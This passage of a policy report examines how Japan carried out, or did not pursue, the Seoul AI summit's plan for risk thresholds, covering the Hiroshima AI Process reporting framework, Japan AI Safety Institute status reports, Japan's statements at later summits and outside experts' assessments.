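Under W3, the governments had less than nine months to develop proposals before the Paris summit. The San Francisco meeting fell between the two summits and brought together the bodies with the most relevant expertise, so it was an obvious chance to make progress. The members issued a joint statement there, agreeing that risk assessments should be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible, among other things, but they did not say what level of risk would be severe.

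The OECD, which includes Japan, held a public consultation on risk thresholds in 2024 and an expert discussion in Paris. Neither produced a threshold that governments adopted.

At the Paris summit, Japan and 61 other countries and regions endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. MIC's slides from December 2025 list the statement's main points as trustworthy AI, existing international initiatives, the public interest, innovation, broad participation and support for developing countries, but do not include thresholds. MIC's officials had the impression that the summit's focus had moved from safety to opportunity, which may partly explain why nobody pressed for the proposals.

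Japan would also have struggled to make its own proposal. Japan AISI could not yet run tests to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and W3 did not make any one government responsible for drafting one. The other signatories do not seem to have produced a joint proposal either.

Some governments have since written a different kind of threshold into law. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The amount of computing is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the threshold does not specify how much risk is too much. Japan's AI Promotion Act has no such threshold.

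In practice, companies now set the thresholds that matter. Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and each promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. The companies were to take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate".

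No Japanese company was among the 16 that first agreed to the commitments or the four that joined later. Two South Korean companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics, did agree to them. The Japanese government therefore had no Japanese company to advise under the commitments, but it could still have proposed thresholds for foreign models available in Japan.

### Disclosure under the Hiroshima AI Process

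The safety initiative Japan brought to the Paris summit was about disclosure. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the OECD launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct. The G7 had agreed to develop it in March 2024, before Seoul, and settled the final questions that December.

Companies and other organisations that develop AI fill in an online questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. The questions fall into seven groups:

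1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and information security
3. reporting on advanced systems
4. governance and incidents
5. labelling AI-generated content
6. research on safety
7. benefits to people and the world

Some questions need only a yes or no, while others require a written explanation, such as how the organisation defines and classifies AI risks. Taking part is voluntary, but organisations that do must answer every question accurately and report once a year.

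Answers from the first 19 organisations, seven of them Japanese, were published in April 2025. By that November there were 24 organisations, including nine from Japan: ABEJA, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had also filed, but Meta had not. Japanese companies have taken up this framework much more readily than the Seoul commitments, probably because Japan's government promotes it and it requires less of them.

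A company could answer every question in the framework in good faith without stating how much risk it would accept. It might report that specialists test its models for dangerous biological knowledge and that a senior committee reviews the results. With a threshold, it would also have to say which result requires stronger safeguards or stops a release. The framework has no passing score, but the published answers let outsiders compare companies' practices and could help governments write thresholds later.

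The answers are also hard to use. At an OECD meeting in November 2025, Japan's representative said that the reports needed to be easier to read and that smaller companies should be considered. OECD staff proposed more standard answer choices and separate versions for developers and users of AI.

### Testing frontier models in 2026

Japan's interest in testing frontier models grew in 2026, largely because of cyberattacks. In June the government released a draft of its second AI plan, which included more cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. The government was thinking of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and similar models, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). It also planned to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities, iTnews reported in *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data from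 US AI firms*. Japan could use such data to repair its systems, but not to determine whether a model is safe to release.

The April paper contains a more direct plan. Japan AISI is to build a testing environment with its partner bodies and use it to check whether people could use new models to cause serious harm. It would start with models from companies that have signed agreements with it, and later test agents and robots. The roadmap to fiscal 2028 includes tests of whether models can help people make chemical and biological weapons, the risk in 1.3. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party wants to go further and have the world's leading developers commission the institute to test their models before release.

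Most of Japan's work on safety testing and risk thresholds is still preparation. The 8.8 billion yen pays for a study of how to test frontier models before release, as a step towards a dedicated facility. Japan AISI does not seem to have published its own test of a frontier model by early December 2026.

One of its partners, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, may have a working system sooner. On 14 October 2026 the institute and the companies Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet announced a platform to test generative AI automatically and repeatedly with borderline questions. They aim to have it running in the next fiscal year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026).

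## How did Japan account for its progress, and how have outsiders judged it?

The Seoul Ministerial Statement did not require governments to report back, and Japan does not seem to have published an account of how it carried out the statement. Japan's progress reports and summit speeches are about Japan AISI and, above all, the Hiroshima AI Process. Outside experts have mostly assessed Japan's overall AI policy or the summit series as a whole, and assessments of how well Japan carried out the statement are hard to find.

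### Japan AISI's status reports

The closest thing to a progress report is the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), a 14-page account of the institute's first year published on 5 February 2025, five days before the Paris summit. It covers Seoul in one short passage among eleven "key events and actions". The passage names the leaders' Seoul Declaration as the outcome. It also says that safety institutes from Japan and elsewhere attended a forum alongside the summit and held bilateral meetings. The report mentions neither the Ministerial Statement nor risk thresholds, although the ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready by the Paris summit.

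The Japanese original, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2024* (2025), has the same single passage, so the omission did not arise in translation. In a companion document, *Fact Sheet of AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), the institute lists five international agreements and major reports on AI principles, including those of the OECD, UNESCO and the Hiroshima process. The list includes neither Seoul text, but it also omits the Bletchley Park declaration, so the institute may simply have left out summit statements.

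Some of the work in the status report does match the Seoul undertakings. At the San Francisco meeting of safety institutes in November 2024, Japan and Singapore co-chaired the session on testing models in several languages. That role is better evidence of Japan's contribution to the multilingual work under 1.6 than the test results alone, which Singapore published. Japanese universities and research bodies also joined a red-teaming contest in Singapore that month. The institute also lists its part in training programmes for developing countries, such as JICA courses for people from eight countries, including Armenia, Uganda and Tonga.

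The closest item to the threshold plan is the institute's intention to work with its foreign counterparts to turn their joint statement on risk assessment into specific actions and evaluation methods.

The institute acknowledges that it had trouble hiring because AI specialists are scarce and civil-service rules limit the terms it can offer. It also describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose many member bodies handle information under different policies, which makes it slow to respond to events. In the Japanese edition, but not the English one, it compares its staff of about 30 with about 60 at the American institute, 100 at the British one and 60 at the EU's AI Office.

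A year later, the institute described the same problems in almost the same words in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (31 March 2026), and its staff was about the same size. The new report lists more work than the last one, including a guide to handling AI incidents, a manual for companies appointing a chief AI officer, and a working group of more than 30 organisations on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment. Most of this work helps companies use AI safely. No section covers risk thresholds or the severe risks in 1.3 and 1.4.

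Both documents mainly record activity. The institute counts its guides, meetings and lectures (60 talks and panels in Japan in the first year), but these numbers don't show whether its work led companies to test their systems better.

### Japan's part in the Paris summit

Matsumoto Hisashi, parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, represented Japan at summit meetings in Paris, according to MOFA's *Press Releases Archive February 2025* (2025). He held the same rank as the MIC officials who attended the ministers' sessions at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.

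Japan signed the statement from the AI Action Summit (2025). The Canadian government published the text with a list of 60 signatories, which does not include the United States or the United Kingdom. MIC later counted 62 signatories, probably because others signed afterwards.

The signatories mentioned Seoul in one sentence, which praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and added that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". Noting a commitment is weaker than reaffirming it, and the signatories did not say whether anyone had carried the commitments out. They promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. The text does not mention thresholds, chemical and biological weapons, or the loss of human oversight.

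More of the Seoul agenda on innovation and inclusivity carried over. The Paris priorities include access to AI for developing countries, the effect of AI on jobs, and its energy use. The signatories wrote that a summit had discussed AI and energy "for the first time", although ministers in Seoul had covered energy in one session.

Of the 27 countries that adopted the Ministerial Statement, 21 signed in Paris, as did the EU. Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States did not. Most of the governments that had planned to develop threshold proposals therefore signed a text that left out the plan, on the occasion they had set for it. Japan was one of them, but it is hard to blame Japan in particular.

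Observers of the summit explain the silence in similar ways. *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), by the consultancy DGA Group, found that the organisers had relegated AI safety to side events and that governments were competing more than coordinating. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. Neither analysis rates Japan's performance.

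In the Japanese edition of its first status report, Japan AISI had already written that international discussions were moving towards treating AI safety and the use of AI together, citing the Paris summit as an example. It also expected the summit to influence whether the network of safety institutes kept its existing topics or chose new ones.

### Delhi, Geneva and the bid to host a summit

Prime Minister Takaichi sent a video message to the next summit, which India hosted in Delhi in February 2026. Uno Yoshimasa, a special adviser to the prime minister, attended in person, according to MOFA's *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

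In *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit*, Takaichi (2026) focused on "trustworthy AI". She presented the Hiroshima process, supported by the Friends Group, as Japan's chief contribution. She announced that an Indian AI company had become a partner. She also described Japan's work with developing countries on AI that reflects their languages and cultures, on training specialists and on joint research. Paragraph 3.2 covers almost exactly the same subjects, but she did not mention Seoul. The only specific risks she named concerned information security.

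Japan was more direct about frontier AI at the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Onishi Yohei, a parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, listed misinformation, violations of privacy and intellectual property, and cyberattacks. He said such risks were becoming more complex and serious as highly capable frontier models emerged. He then turned to the Hiroshima process and cooperation with developing countries. He did not mention Seoul, thresholds or either of the severe risks the ministers had singled out.

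| Account or statement | Date | What it includes about Seoul | Risks it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AISI, first status report | February 2025 | The leaders' Declaration only | Mostly harms from everyday use, and security |
| Paris statement, which Japan signed | February 2025 | Praise for the summit; "notes" its commitments | Information integrity |
| Takaichi in Delhi | February 2026 | Nothing | Information security |
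| Onishi in Geneva | July 2026 | Nothing | Misinformation, privacy, intellectual property, cyberattacks |

Short speeches omit a lot, so the lack of any mention of Seoul is weak evidence that Japan had dropped the undertakings. The pattern does show that the government wants credit for the Hiroshima process, which Japan started and whose Friends Group it still leads, rather than for the Seoul summit, which Britain and Korea hosted.

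Onishi may have said more in his private meetings with representatives of the United Arab Emirates, Spain, Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, all of which had adopted the Ministerial Statement. The topics included the risks of frontier AI and Japan's wish to host a summit, according to MOFA's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026). MOFA does not record any discussion of thresholds.

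In a joint statement on AI with Takaichi on 1 April 2026, President Macron welcomed Japan's bid to host an AI summit, according to MOFA's summary. The two leaders also agreed to start a high-level dialogue on AI and to cooperate more closely on the safety and security risks of AI models. Japan had no date for a summit by July. According to MOFA's press release, Onishi announced that Japan "would host" one, but in the speech he said only that Japan "intends to host the AI Summit at the earliest opportunity". A host has a large say in the agenda, so a summit in Japan would be a natural place for the government to return to thresholds if it wanted to.

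### The case for a flexible approach

Some of the praise for Japan was reported by its own government. After the Friends Group met in Tokyo in February 2025, MIC reported that the participating countries had strongly supported Japan's leadership on AI governance. This is weak evidence of what they thought, because MIC chaired the meeting and guests seldom criticise their host.

Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the think tank CSIS, gives a more independent judgement. In *Japan Shifting AI Strategy*, Habuka (2025) asked whether the proposals in the interim report that led to the AI Promotion Act suited the risks, and whether companies could realistically follow them. He found the reliance on existing laws and voluntary measures "reasonable" because, in his view, AI mostly amplifies familiar dangers and creates few fundamentally new ones.

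Habuka also describes how Japan's policy changed after Seoul. In February 2024 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed new rules for large AI models, and a government white paper did the same in May, the month of the summit. By February 2025 the study group had rejected the idea. Habuka attributes the change to President Trump's return, doubts in Europe about heavy regulation, the difficulty of assessing advanced models, and the ruling party's loss of its majority in October 2024. He does not discuss the threshold plan, but the same factors would have made it less attractive to Japanese officials.

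One of the study group's arguments is close to the thinking behind W3. As Habuka summarises it, the group opposed rules based on the computing power that went into a model or its number of users, and preferred to judge the actual risk. A risk threshold would do that, but the proposals Habuka describes do not include one. The group asked the responsible ministries to study chemical, biological and nuclear threats further.

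His criticisms are mainly about procedure. He faults the study group for holding closed discussions and wants a more open process with experts from many fields. He also warns that startups often lack the means to manage AI risks, and asks the government to help them with clearer legal guidance and testing methods. Japan AISI's free testing tool, released seven months later, partly meets that request.

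### Doubts about frontier risks

Tagui Ichikawa is more critical, though also sympathetic to voluntary rules. In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a CSIS paper from June 2025, Ichikawa compared the share of sentences about governance in each government's AI strategy. It was 2.5% in Japan's 2022 strategy, against 65% for the EU, 26% for the United States and 24% for Britain. The comparison is rough, because the American text is a website and the European one is a white paper. Japan's strategy also predates ChatGPT and the Seoul summit, so its low share is better evidence of where Japan started than of what it did later.

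Ichikawa argues that voluntary guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms and that malicious actors ignore them. The second weakness is serious for paragraph 1.3, which is about terrorists and other non-state groups. Guidelines can't restrain these groups directly, so they help only if the developers of capable models follow them and build effective safeguards.

Ichikawa thinks voluntary rules may still work in Japan because most Japanese businesses accept official guidance as a normal part of dealing with government. This is a good argument for banks or manufacturers that use AI, but it is much less reassuring about frontier models, because the leading developers are American and Chinese and have no such tradition with Japanese ministries. Defenders of the voluntary approach could answer that several of the American developers have filed reports under the Hiroshima framework,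 although those reports set no limit on risk.

The Chinese model DeepSeek is a useful test of the disagreement. Its release in January 2025 drew wide attention in Japan, and many Japanese technology companies began to build on it. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and modify it. Habuka argues that these companies can largely make up for missing safeguards by training the model further. That would protect their own customers, but it would not stop someone from downloading the original and using it to cause harm. This is why the ministers' decision to measure risk before mitigation matters so much for open models.

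Ichikawa also gives a cultural explanation for Japan's preference for voluntary rules, arguing that Japanese people worry less than Westerners about future AI threatening humanity, partly because of Shinto and Buddhist ideas about objects and partly because popular culture shows robots as friends. This may partly explain the lack of pressure for strict rules. But the paper's evidence is mostly broad contrasts between "Western" and "Eastern" views, and Kiuchi told foreign journalists that the Japanese public had many concerns about AI. Ichikawa and Kiuchi could both be right if people worry about fraud or privacy but not about losing control of AI.

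Staffing is a more practical explanation. Ichikawa notes that only MIC and METI have much expertise in AI, and that the Cabinet Office, which writes national strategy, borrows officials from them for short periods. These officials would find it hard to keep track of an undertaking that no office is responsible for.

Ichikawa's broadest finding is that Japan's government has put more effort into making countries' rules compatible than into reducing AI risks at home. The speeches in Delhi and Geneva fit this finding. This emphasis is not necessarily a fault, because a country that imports most of its frontier AI depends on what foreign developers and governments do.

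Taira Masaaki, who was digital minister in early 2025, is a prominent advocate in Japanese politics for addressing severe AI risks. He has named cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that evolve autonomously and the loss of human control as dangers that no country can handle alone. According to Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age*, he wants international governance modelled on that of nuclear weapons, and insists that China take part. He fears that if only Western countries tighten their rules, others will advance without limits. China joined the ministers' talks in Seoul but did not adopt their statement. It signed the later statement in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not.
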